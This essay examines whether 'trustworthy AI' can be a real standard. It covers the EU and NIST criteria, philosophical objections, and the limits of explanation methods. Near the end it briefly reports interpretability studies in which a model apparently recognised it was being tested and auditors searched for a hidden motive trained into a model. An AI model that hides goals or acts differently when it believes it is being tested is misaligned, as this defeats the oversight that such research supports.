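# Is trustworthiness an achievable standard for AI systems or only an aspiration?

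## What do official definitions of trustworthy AI ask for?

Governments, standards bodies and companies use the term "trustworthy AI" for artificial intelligence that people would be justified in relying on. Policy documents define trustworthiness as a set of properties, including safety and fairness, that would justify this reliance. Philosophers use the word to mean deserving trust, and some deny that a machine can deserve it. Policy writers have mostly not addressed that objection and have worked on the list of properties instead.

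The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an AI system as any machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers chatbots, programs that rank job applicants, and programs that flag tumors on hospital scans. One list of properties has to apply to all of them, which partly explains why the lists are so general.

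### Two lists of seven

The European list is the older one. Its drafters were the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel that the European Commission appointed. They put out a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text in April 2019. Under the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a trustworthy system is lawful, ethical and robust, and robustness takes in the system's social environment as well as its engineering. The group then broke this down into seven requirements:

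- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed choices about the system and can step in when it goes wrong.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system resists attack, has a fallback plan, and gives accurate and repeatable results.
- Privacy and data governance: the maker protects personal data and controls who has access to it.
- Transparency: the maker keeps records of data and decisions, can explain outputs, and tells people when they are dealing with a machine.
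- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and works for people with disabilities.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the maker considers energy use and the effects on social life and democracy.
- Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people whom it harms can get redress.

NIST released its AI framework in January 2023 at the direction of Congress. The framework's chapter on trustworthiness, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, including management of harmful bias. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the rest, since a system that does its job badly gains little from being private or well documented. Reliability here means performing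 a stated task correctly, at a stated rate, under stated conditions. The international definition that NIST quotes ("as required, without failure") appears stricter, but a requirement can itself allow some errors.

The two lists largely overlap. Both include privacy, safety, security, transparency, accountability and fairness, under slightly different headings.

NIST lists explainability by name, while the European group treats it as part of transparency. NIST also distinguishes transparency, which concerns what happened in the system, from explainability, which concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability, which concerns why it reached that decision and what the decision means for the user. Most of the debate uses "explainability" more broadly, to mean the degree to which people can learn the true reasons a system gave an output, in terms they understand.

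Human oversight is the first item on the European list but has no heading of its own on the American one. NIST includes it under safety, where one of several practical measures is the ability to shut down or modify a misbehaving system. NIST also says that some systems may need no human oversight, such as a model that improves video compression. Both treatments are based on the idea of control, which is people's ability to notice that a system is going wrong and to correct or stop it.

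Only the European group lists societal and environmental well-being among the properties that make a system trustworthy. NIST instead counts damage to society and the planet among the harms that organizations should manage. This is partly reasonable, because an error rate is a design property that a system's maker can build in and test. The system's effect on an election or a labor market is a social impact, which depends on much besides the system. But the distinction isn't clean, since NIST describes all seven of its own characteristics as "socio-technical", meaning that they depend partly on the people and organizations around the machine.

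### When the items conflict

Both sets of drafters accept that a developer cannot maximize everything at once. The European group expected tensions between its requirements and between the ethical principles behind them. Its example was predictive policing, which might reduce crime, but through surveillance that infringes on liberty and privacy. The group asked developers to reason openly about such trade-offs, document them, and not proceed with the system in that form if no trade-off is ethically acceptable.

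NIST gives more technical examples of trade-offs. A model that people can interpret may predict less accurately than an opaque one. Making a system more interpretable may also expose private information. Where data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, which can then affect decisions about fairness. Analysis can reveal the existence and size of such a trade-off, but in NIST's view it cannot determine how to settle the trade-off, because that depends on the values at stake in the particular use.

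NIST also holds that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". If improving one characteristic worsens another, and the weakest one determines how trustworthy the whole system is, then some systems have a limit that no amount of effort can raise. A developer could still reach a moderate level on every characteristic, though whether anyone has defined that level is a separate question.

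### Is the NIST list still current?

NIST's framework is still current, though perhaps not for long. In 2023, NIST planned to formally review it by 2028 at the latest, but the White House intervened first. According to a notice above the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST reports that a revised version is in progress.

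Meanwhile, NIST has added to the old text without replacing it. The project's home page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists updates including a companion profile on generative AI from July 2024 and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. NIST's general topic page for the field, which dates from 2017 and was last changed on September 30, 2026, is now titled *Super intelligence*, but it still lists the framework under its original title.

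NIST's list at the end of 2026 is still the seven characteristics from 2023. Fairness seems most likely to be affected by the revision, since the 2023 text explains it through "concerns for equality and equity". But the White House instruction, as NIST reports it, is about references and does not mention fairness itself.

### Having a property and showing it

A third official definition is much shorter. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a joint vocabulary of trustworthiness in 2022, from which NIST took several of its terms. It defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The definition lists no specific properties, and which ones matter depends on who the stakeholders are and what they expect. This is convenient, but it is also a weakness, because a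 patient, a hospital and an insurer may expect incompatible things from the same program, and stakeholders who expect little are easy to satisfy.

The last four words matter more here. Under this definition, a system that met every expectation would not be trustworthy if its maker had no way to show it. Such a system lacks what is usually called assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence others can check, that a system has a claimed property. Suppose two programs that flag tumors miss the same share of them. One maker has tested its program on ten thousand scans with known diagnoses and let outside laboratories repeat the test, while the other has tried its program on a few dozen scans and kept the results private. A hospital has assurance only about the first program's accuracy.

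If nobody can verify a system's safety, the system does not meet the ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to call it trustworthy, but it does not show that the system is dangerous. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's opening chapter, warns that failure to measure a system's risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

Assurance is harder to get for most current AI than for older software. In rule-based software, a programmer writes each step, so an inspector can read the rules for, say, a tax calculation and compare them with the tax code. In a system that learns from data, engineers choose examples and a training method, and a computer then adjusts a very large number of internal values until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and reading the values does not reveal it. There may also be no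 document like the tax code to compare it with, because people use machine learning largely for tasks that no one knows how to specify completely, such as recognizing a face or drafting a letter.

An appendix to NIST's framework describes how AI risks differ from those of traditional software. The training data may not represent the setting in which people will use the system, and may become outdated as that setting changes. Some tasks have no recorded correct answer to test against. Changes during training can fundamentally alter performance, and developers have trouble predicting how large pre-trained models will fail. Testers may not know what to test. In January 2023, NIST concluded that developers could not document AI practices to the standard expected of traditional engineering "for all but the simplest of cases". Testing methods have advanced since then, but the framework still includes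 NIST's statement that there was a lack of consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods for risk and trustworthiness". This is a problem because the ISO/IEC definition makes verifiability part of trustworthiness, and the people who write the guidance had not agreed on how to verify it.

### Duty and aspiration

Requirements like these can usefully be sorted with a distinction that the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller drew in *The Morality of Law* (1964), between a morality of duty and a morality of aspiration. The morality of duty consists of the basic rules that an ordered society needs. People who break those rules deserve blame, and people who keep them get no particular credit. The morality of aspiration describes human life at its best, and someone who falls short of it has missed something but has not done wrong.

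Fuller borrowed a comparison from Adam Smith, in which duties are like the rules of grammar and aspirations are like the principles critics use to judge fine writing. We can check whether a verb agrees with its subject, but nobody can name the point at which prose becomes elegant enough. Fuller also placed duty and aspiration on a single scale, with a pointer to mark where duty ends, and he thought a great deal of moral argument was really about where to put the pointer. He warned that setting duties too high stifles experiment, and that treating duties as aspirations leads people to weigh their obligations against standards of their own. Later in the book he counted rules that demand the impossible among the ways a lawmaker can fail to make law at all.

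By the same distinction, trustworthiness in AI is a standard if it has a threshold, a test of whether a system reaches it, and a consequence for failing. A hypothetical rule could require a tumor-flagging program to miss at most 2 percent of tumors on scans from hospitals new to it, require an independent laboratory to run the trial, and keep programs that fail off the market. If existing programs can pass, the standard is also achievable. "The program should treat all patients fairly" is an aspiration as it stands, because it can guide a developer's work for years without defining when that work is finished.

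The table sorts the listed requirements by how close their official wording comes to a threshold.

| Requirement | Threshold in the European or NIST text | What would turn it into one |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and accuracy | Blank spaces for one | A rate, a period, and conditions of use |
| Safety | Absolute wording (no danger to life, health, property or the environment) under "defined conditions" | A definition of the conditions, and a tolerable level of risk |
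| Robustness, security and resilience | Partial: the system should keep working through unexpected events | A list of the events and attacks it must survive |
| Human oversight | Partial: a stop function exists or it does not | A measure of whether people notice trouble in time to use it |
| Transparency and accountability | Partial: records exist or they do not | A rule on how much information is enough, and for whom |
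| Privacy | None, though data protection law supplies some rules | A limit on what outsiders can infer about a person |
| Explainability | None: explanations vary with the listener's role and skill | A test of whether an explanation is true and the listener understands it |
| Fairness | None: NIST notes that ideas of fairness differ among cultures | A choice among rival measures |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Agreement on which effects count and who answers for them |

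No row contains a number. The upper rows are worded as duties but leave out the figures, which engineers in other fields routinely supply. The lower rows aren't worded as duties either. An inspector can check that records and stop functions exist, which is useful, but existence is a much weaker property than the one people care about.

NIST deliberately leaves the choice of metrics and "precise threshold values" to human judgment. It doesn't prescribe how much risk is tolerable, because this varies with the use, and it rejects zero risk as a target, because no organization can eliminate every failure. It wants providers to document the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after protective measures, so that users know about it. NIST says organizations should follow their sector's risk limits where these exist and otherwise "define reasonable risk tolerance" for themselves. This is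 sensible advice for a general framework, but it means that where no sector rule exists, a company may write the standard its own system has to meet.

The official definitions also include few tests, and few consequences for failing them. In July 2020 the European group followed its guidelines with a checklist, which developers fill in themselves and which has no pass mark. NIST's framework is voluntary. Its closest thing to a duty is a rule that where severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should cease safely until the organization can manage the risks. This rule sets a condition for stopping, but the organization itself decides when the condition is met, and NIST imposes no penalty if it carries on.

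The European Union has since given many of these requirements legal force. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few practices outright and places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. These are systems used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, or as safety parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, give users adequate information, make human oversight possible, and attend to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These duties draw on the expert group's seven requirements, which the Act's preamble cites as non-binding principles. Lawmakers left environmental well-being largely to voluntary codes of conduct. The high-risk duties have yet to take effect, but companies that breach them will face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover,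 whichever is higher for a large firm. Many of the duties use words such as "appropriate" instead of setting a threshold.

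## Can a machine be trustworthy, or only reliable?

Several philosophers think the official lists are mistaken in principle, because a machine is the wrong kind of thing to be trustworthy. They use "trust" more narrowly than people who say they trust their brakes or their bathroom scales, and they distinguish it from reliance.

### Trust and reliance

People rely on a thing when they act on the assumption that it will do what they expect, as a driver relies on a seat belt. The moral philosopher Annette Baier argued in "Trust and Antitrust" (1986) that trust in a person involves more. She wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", a remark that Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, lists as one source of the distinction between trust and reliance. A friend who passes on a secret has betrayed someone in a way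 that a failed seat belt has not, even if the failure kills the driver.

Philosophers disagree about what someone must have to be capable of betrayal. Baier required goodwill towards the person who trusts. Karen Jones added that trustworthy people treat the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to act. Katherine Hawley dropped the requirement of goodwill and asked only that people keep their commitments and avoid taking on ones they can't keep. Other writers require responsibility, so that it makes sense to blame whoever breaks the trust. A seat belt meets none of these conditions, and on the usual view neither does software.

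### The charge of "conceptual nonsense"

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger belonged to the expert group that wrote the European guidelines, but he attacked the final text in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* when it appeared in April 2019. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces the main passages. Metzinger called the guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", since only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He added that good, robust AI will make an untrustworthy company or government more effective at behaving unethically.

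That warning would stand even if machines could be trustworthy. Suppose a government uses a very accurate face recognition system to find dissidents. The system would also fail under the European guidelines, which require AI to be lawful and ethical as well as robust. But it would fail because of how the government uses it, and greater accuracy would only make things worse.

Metzinger also made the political accusation usually called ethics washing, which means adopting the language of ethics to deflect criticism and resist regulation, without any commitment to behave ethically. Times Higher Education reported his warning to university leaders that corporations cultivate ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation. He had some grounds for suspicion. The Zurich ethicist Michele Loi wrote in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, a response to the 2018 draft, that 24 of the group's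 52 members represented business and only 5 came from civil society. Haggstrom (2019), a Swedish mathematician who had worked with Metzinger on text that the group did not use, shared his disappointment and agreed with the accusation.

A group's membership shows who could have weakened a text, but not that they did. Metzinger thought the guidelines were the best in the world on their subject, though he also called them a compromise he was not proud of. If companies hoped guidelines would replace law in Europe, the AI Act has disappointed them, at least on paper. Even if the accusation about motives is right, a phrase can be useful for marketing and still describe something real, so the conceptual objection needs its own argument.

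### Ryan's argument

The philosopher Mark Ryan gives a much fuller version of the objection in *In AI We Trust* (2020). He starts with trust between people. Someone who trusts another person to do something must be confident that they will do it, believe them competent, and be vulnerable if they fail. The trusted person must also be capable of betrayal and, on most theories, must act from the right sort of motive. A passenger can be confident in a self-driving car, believe it competent, and be seriously harmed if it isn't. But Ryan argues that the car cannot betray its passenger and has no motive of the required kind.

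Ryan tests AI against three theories of trust. On the rational theory, to trust people is to predict, mostly from their past behavior, that they will perform. AI easily meets this standard, but he thinks this theory describes reliance rather than trust. On the affective theory, the trusted party acts out of goodwill and is moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. AI fails here because nothing matters to it. On the normative theory, the trusted party has a commitment to the person who trusts them and deserves blame for breaking it. AI fails again because it cannot bear moral responsibility.

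Ryan uses an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter to show that being predictable is not enough to be trustworthy. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behavior and rely on it, but he isn't trustworthy. This is a convincing account of what "trustworthy" means. The example also shows how much reliance can achieve, because the women get decent treatment from a man with no goodwill towards them. Regulators mostly aim for results like that and may not need the richer kind of trust.

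The philosopher Herman Tavani imagines urgently needing to get his wife to a hospital while a robot chauffeur refuses to run a red light and resists his attempts to take control of the car. He would feel let down, but he concedes that calling this betrayal would be unfair, because the robot could not freely have done anything else.

Ryan's argument is slightly dated. He wrote about narrow AI, meaning systems for limited tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. He also described a machine's emotional reactions as programmed responses. General-purpose chatbots have since become everyday products, and nobody programs their replies one by one. This weakens his description of AI more than his conclusion, because a chatbot can express concern without feeling it, and there is still no obvious way to hold one morally responsible. His objection would not apply to a future system that did have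 feelings or responsibilities.

The other weak point is the decision to exclude prediction from the meaning of "trust". As Freiman notes, economists usually discuss trust in terms of calculation and risk. They aren't obviously misusing the word, and if their usage is legitimate, AI can be trustworthy. The dispute is therefore partly about vocabulary, and policymakers need a further reason to care which side is right.

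### Who answers for a "trustworthy" product?

Ryan's further reason concerns responsibility. If an official document describes a product as trustworthy, people may start to hold the product responsible for its failures instead of the company behind it, and the company may welcome this. Suppose a highly automated car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making system. Ryan thinks it would be absurd for the manufacturer to avoid responsibility by citing the car's autonomy.

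Ryan is arguing against Andreas Matthias, who held that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to take responsibility for its actions. Ryan replies that companies have a duty to ensure their products do not harm people, and that a machine's autonomy is no excuse. If this makes developers more cautious, he considers that a benefit. Freiman reports a similar argument from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who points out that institutions are also complex and autonomous, but they can keep logs of who did what and why, and people can hold them to account. Bryson sees no reason to expect less of companies that make software.

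The Open Knowledge Foundation, a nonprofit, uses aircraft as an example. Nobody speaks of a "trustworthy plane". The industry uses narrower terms such as safety and compliance, and passengers trust the surrounding system: the training of pilots, the oversight of aircraft design, and the safety standards in the law. Aviation agencies in other countries generally accepted the US certification of a new plane because they trusted American oversight. After the Boeing 737 MAX scandal, agencies around the world asked to certify that plane themselves, because they had lost trust in the certification process as well as confidence in the machine.

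By the foundation's count, most of the European group's seven requirements are about oversight and accountability, and only technical robustness and part of transparency are about the machine's performance. The foundation fears that a single label will hide this difference, much as an organic sticker lets shoppers buy fruit without asking how the farm works. Officials might then not ask whether a particular tool suits their purpose, or whether they should use one at all.

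The comparison has limits, because aviation regulators do certify machines, and "airworthiness" describes the plane itself. Unlike "trustworthiness", however, it has an agreed technical and legal meaning. The European guidelines also explicitly extend trustworthiness to the people and processes around a system, so the charge fits the label better than the document, although more people will see the label than read the guidelines.

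In *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, Reinhardt (2022) examined roughly 100 sets of AI guidelines and found no principle that all of them connect with trust. She concluded that "trustworthy" was turning into an umbrella term for everything people consider good. She compared the result to a mythical "land of plenty", where everything is available at once and nothing conflicts.

She also noticed a tension between trust and checking. People fall back on trust when they can't find out how something works, or when finding out takes too many resources. Transparency reduces that uncertainty, and so the need for trust. Commenting on the draft guidelines, Loi similarly argued that trusting others characteristically means relying on them without checking. The ISO/IEC demand for verifiability seems almost the reverse. It is closer to what Reinhardt calls institutionalized distrust, such as binding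 standards and compulsory audits, which she suspects AI may need.

### Obligations without goodwill

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, reply that goodwill is the wrong test. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfill one's obligations. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, class this theory as non-anthropocentric, meaning that it does not define trustworthiness by human psychology. Simion and Kelp think machines can have obligations because machines have functions. A heart's function is to pump blood, so there is a way it should work, whether or not it feels anything.

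A machine can get its function from its designers' intentions or from the history of its type. Its design function is what its designers intended it to do. It also has what philosophers call an etiological function if earlier machines of its type did something useful that helps explain why the type still exists. Cutting is a knife's function in both senses.

Suppose the designers of a program that looks for tumors on scans have left it unable to recognize the most common kind. The program works exactly as designed, so a theory that considered only the design would imply that it is trustworthy. Simion and Kelp can call it untrustworthy, because diagnostic programs exist because they find tumors, and this function takes priority over the design when the two conflict. On their account, a program becomes more trustworthy as its disposition to meet its obligations gets stronger, and people can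 call it trustworthy outright once it passes a threshold that depends on the context, including the practical interests of the people making the judgment.

An advantage of this theory is that it gives a reason for putting a property on an official list. A credit-scoring program plausibly has to be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. Simion and Kelp think a diagnostic program need not be particularly explainable to patients, who would understand little of a complicated diagnosis however much explanation they got. (Doctors might want more.)

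J. Adam Carter, another philosopher, admires the theory but thinks it calls too many systems untrustworthy. It suits diagnostic programs because their function is to represent the world accurately, but most AI has some other function. YouTube's recommender system, for example, exists to keep people watching, and researchers have linked it to the spread of conspiracy videos. If every function creates obligations of the relevant kind, the recommender is fully trustworthy as long as it holds people's attention, which Carter finds unacceptable. If only the function of representing things accurately counts, the recommender is rightly classed as untrustworthy, but so is most other AI, including AlphaCode, a DeepMind program that writes code to solve programming puzzles and seems harmless.

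Simion and Kelp could perhaps answer by specifying who has to benefit. They explain etiological functions through past benefits, and a recommender benefits advertisers and viewers in different ways. If only the benefit to viewers counted, a recommender that misled them would not qualify as trustworthy, while AlphaCode still could. But someone would have to choose whose benefit counts, just as someone has to choose which stakeholders count under the ISO/IEC definition. The theory also has trouble with new types of system, which have no record of success from which to derive obligations.

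Song and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether anything without agency can have obligations. Carter rejected this objection because Simion and Kelp need only claim that functions set norms. He seems right, but a heart that stops has malfunctioned without betraying anyone. Simion and Kelp therefore appear to keep the word "trustworthy" by giving up the possibility of betrayal, which for Baier separated trust from reliance.

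### Two concepts, or four

In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) accept that current AI has no motives, goodwill or moral obligations, but still defend the phrase "trustworthy AI". They point out that philosophers disagree about which relationships count as trust, so testing definitions against examples cannot settle the matter. They instead judge the phrase by its usefulness, and argue that it covers ethical requirements that "reliable" leaves out.

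Their main example is software that detects skin cancer. In tests, such systems have matched and often outperformed doctors, but some do significantly worse on dark skin. The systems are also opaque, which makes it nearly impossible to reconstruct how one reached a wrong diagnosis. It is also unclear who is responsible for the mistake.

Zanotti and colleagues propose two concepts of trust with a common core. Trust in a person and trust in AI both require reliability and something more, and both matter when people are vulnerable and unsure of the outcome. Someone on a rickety ladder trusts the person holding it partly because that person has a moral obligation not to let go on purpose. With AI, the extra element consists of features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. Zanotti and colleagues don't extend the idea to elevators or thermostats, because AI makes high-stakes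 decisions more independently and more opaquely.

Part of the skin cancer example needs no new concept, because an ordinary reliability test can find the failure if the developer states the program's error rate separately for dark and light skin. The questions about responsibility and oversight go beyond reliability, but they concern the people who make and use the software. Song and colleagues similarly object that people, not algorithms, provide accountability and data governance. But Zanotti and colleagues reasonably reply to the critics that if developers stretched "reliability" to include ethics, they might treat ethics as something to finish at the design stage, which would also take responsibility away from humans.

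Song and colleagues prefer to judge the whole network around a system: the technology, its developers, the professionals who use it, and the legal and social institutions. This lets someone who thinks trust requires goodwill call the technology reliable and the network trustworthy. They set a minimum threshold for each part, which should prevent an accurate program from making up for a negligent company. The Open Knowledge Foundation describes aviation in a similar way.

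A single definition may be too much to hope for. Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemologies of trust*, drew on discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University and found four views of trust behind the one phrase:

- The technocratic view treats trust as a matter of measurement.
- The relational view treats it as a social contract between agents.
- The critical view sets trust against power.
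- The pragmatic view looks to everyday verification.

They call trust a "boundary object", a term from sociology for something that different groups share but interpret differently. They attribute the failure to define trustworthy AI to these differences, not to a technical gap that more work would fill.

Other recent work illustrates the relational view. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) draws on African philosophical traditions in which trust creates duties on both sides, and the person who trusts has a duty to accept vulnerability. Song and colleagues describe the Confucian virtue of *xìn*, which requires judging whether a promise is still right to keep. For example, someone who promises to help a friend and then learns that the friend is a murderer should withhold the help. A machine that always did what it had promised would be very reliable but would lack this virtue.

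Discussions at one university can't show how common each of the four views is, but they help explain why the two sides so often talk past each other. A low error rate might satisfy someone who thinks of trust as measurement, but even a lower one would not satisfy someone who wants to know who gains power when the public trusts a system.

### What the dispute changes

The two sides differ less in practice than in vocabulary. Ryan wants to replace the term "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and hold companies responsible for it. Zanotti and colleagues want reliable systems, ethical safeguards and human oversight, but would keep the term "trustworthy AI". A hospital choosing a tumor-detection program could ask for much the same evidence on either view.

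The critics' version is easier to turn into an achievable standard because it separates two requirements that the word "trustworthy" combines. Others must be able to check the evidence that the system is reliable, and identifiable people must answer for what it does. A trial can show whether a tumor-detection program misses more tumors than its maker stated, but whether a patient whose tumor it missed will get compensation depends on the law and on whether anyone kept records. Fairness and explainability remain in this version, partly as error rates for different groups and partly as duties that the people responsible for the system owe to the people it affects.

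There may not always be an accountable person either, and Matthias's objection still has some force here. A law can make a company pay for damage whether or not anyone there understood the product. But it is harder to blame people for failing to prevent a harm they could not have foreseen or stopped. If the critics are right, a machine cannot be held accountable, so explanation and control matter mainly because they determine how far people can be held accountable for what it does.

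## Do the criteria require explanations that cannot be given?

People are easier to hold accountable for what a machine does when someone can find out why it did it. Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger, computer scientists at two Austrian universities, argue in the magazine *ERCIM News* that nobody can find this out for much of today's AI. They think this undermines most of the official criteria, not only explainability.

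Kieseberg and colleagues argue that several other items on the two official lists depend on explainability, especially those on bias, non-discrimination, accountability and transparency. On this view, nobody can show that a hiring program is unbiased without knowing what it bases its rankings on. The standard security testing tools also work badly on systems, such as large trained networks, whose behavior emerges from training and has no known explanation. Kieseberg and colleagues conclude that trustworthy AI is "difficult to impossible" to develop for many applications, including the ones they expect to drive the technology in the coming years. Their example is a cancer detection system that keeps learning from a doctor's corrections.

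In an earlier version of the argument, from 2023, the group rejected the obvious remedy of using simpler systems that people can follow. They would not give up ten percentage points of accuracy in cancer detection to get an explanation. The figure is hypothetical, but the point is strong. If an opaque program finds 900 of 1,000 tumors and an explainable one finds 800, choosing the explainable one means missing a hundred more tumors. The group would rather drop the requirement for explanations and ask only that people can detect failures and correct them or shut the system down.

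Not every system requires this choice. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple models often predict about as well as opaque ones when the data come in tables with meaningful columns, such as income and late payments. A lender may therefore have less justification for using an opaque model than a hospital that analyzes scans. For the hospital, the argument depends on whether explanations are impossible to give and whether the other criteria require them.

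### What attribution scores leave out

The most common way to explain a single output is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed. A loan applicant might learn that income added 20 points to her score and a late payment took off 5. Two popular methods are SHAP and Integrated Gradients. SHAP adds an input to various combinations of the others and averages the resulting changes in the output. Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the actual case and adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along the way.

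Both methods are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between this output and the baseline output. Both are also linear, meaning that if a model handles its inputs separately, each input's score depends only on that input's part of the model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) that methods with these two seemingly desirable properties can do no better than random guessing at questions people want answered.

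Suppose a lender's program looks only at income and gives a baseline applicant a score of 50 and another applicant 70. Completeness requires the attribution for the second applicant's income to be +20, the difference between the scores. If the program's score keeps rising with income, a raise would help her. If the score peaks just below her income and then falls, perhaps because the program has linked high stated incomes with fraud, a raise would hurt her. The attribution is +20 in both cases, so she cannot tell from it whether a raise would help.

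The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Near the case in question, a model's output might rise or fall with income. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, it contains a model of each kind with the same attribution scores. The same holds for any other two ways a model might behave near that case. If a user's method for reading the scores is guaranteed to recognize rising models 80 percent of the time, its guarantee for falling models can therefore be no higher than 20 percent. Someone who ignored the scores and answered "rising" at random 80 percent of the time would do equally well.

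This is a worst-case result, and ordinary training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They tested whether the attributions showed which way to change an input, and whether changing it affected the output at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that look only at the model's slope near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when inputs are correlated, scores for individual inputs cannot represent even some very simple functions, although scores for groups of inputs can.

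These results undermine particular methods, but Bilodeau and colleagues write that "the goals of interpretability are not impossible to achieve". They propose changing the input and running the model again. In one example, a user wants to know whether any of the ten pixels where a watermark appears affects the output. If the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs will find a real effect more than 90 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs the user wants to vary together, so this method can answer a few specific questions but cannot give a complete account of the model.

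### Reading the inside of a model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to use a network's internal values to work out the computation it performs. This is difficult mainly because a single artificial neuron often responds to unrelated things. Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued in a 2026 blog post that people have misread such cases. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, he re-examined a neuron in an early image-recognition model that responded to both cars and cats, and found that it was responding to a V shape common to both. Some researchers greeted the post as a historic advance, but Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings.

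The usual approach is to train a second, more readable network to imitate part of the first, and to label its units by the inputs that activate them, so that an auditor can read the labels. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how stable these readings are in five families of small open models. They reworded sentences while trying to keep the meaning, then compared the 20 most active units before and after, measuring overlap as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap was between 0.37 and 0.79 after a one-word change, depending on the model and the type of second network, and between 0.13 and 0.54 after another model rephrased the whole sentence. In their illustration, the labels for a request about cultivating a pathogen change to labels about workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would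 let the request through.

The stand-in is responsible for only part of this. One of the models changed its own prediction of the next word in 21 percent of the mildest rewordings, so its internal computation had probably changed too. But Ladner and Althoff also compared the stand-ins directly with the parts they imitate and found large mismatches, which grew in the later layers. They cut the guaranteed maximum error of one stand-in by about 90 percent by retraining it. They also offer what they believe are the first formal guarantees for this kind of interpretation, though these cover single layers of small models. Methods that trace the computation of the real network, without a stand-in, do not yet scale to the most capable models. According to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), most detailed analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks.

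AI companies have tried more direct methods on their own large models. In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of a model turns the internal values at a given moment into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the values from the text alone. Training rewards texts that allow a good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the internal values this way (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the text indicated that the model had already chosen "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, converted the difference back into internal values, and added these to the model's own. This redirected the rhyme about half the time.

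Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on a standard set of coding problems, the method's texts indicated that the model believed it was being tested in 26 percent of cases, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. In another experiment, auditors had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The method raised their success rate from less than 3 percent to between 12 and 15 percent, but they still failed in most attempts.

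The texts also contain false statements. In the couplet example, one text quoted a line about a white jacket that did not appear in the conversation. Researchers can catch errors about the conversation by rereading it, but they have no independent record of what the model was computing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely more on broad themes than on details, and look for confirmation by other methods.

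A second line of work gets closer to showing what caused an answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a set of internal patterns, the "J-space", each linked to a word that the model might go on to use. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" becomes active before it answers 8. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. This is good evidence that the "spider" pattern produced the answer, and it meets a fairly demanding standard of explanation. In an invited commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open model.

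But the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When Anthropic removed it, the model lost almost all of its ability to do multi-step reasoning, but it still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and judged whether a text was positive or negative about as well as before. A readable account of the J-space would therefore leave out much of what happens in quick classification, which many high-risk systems perform.

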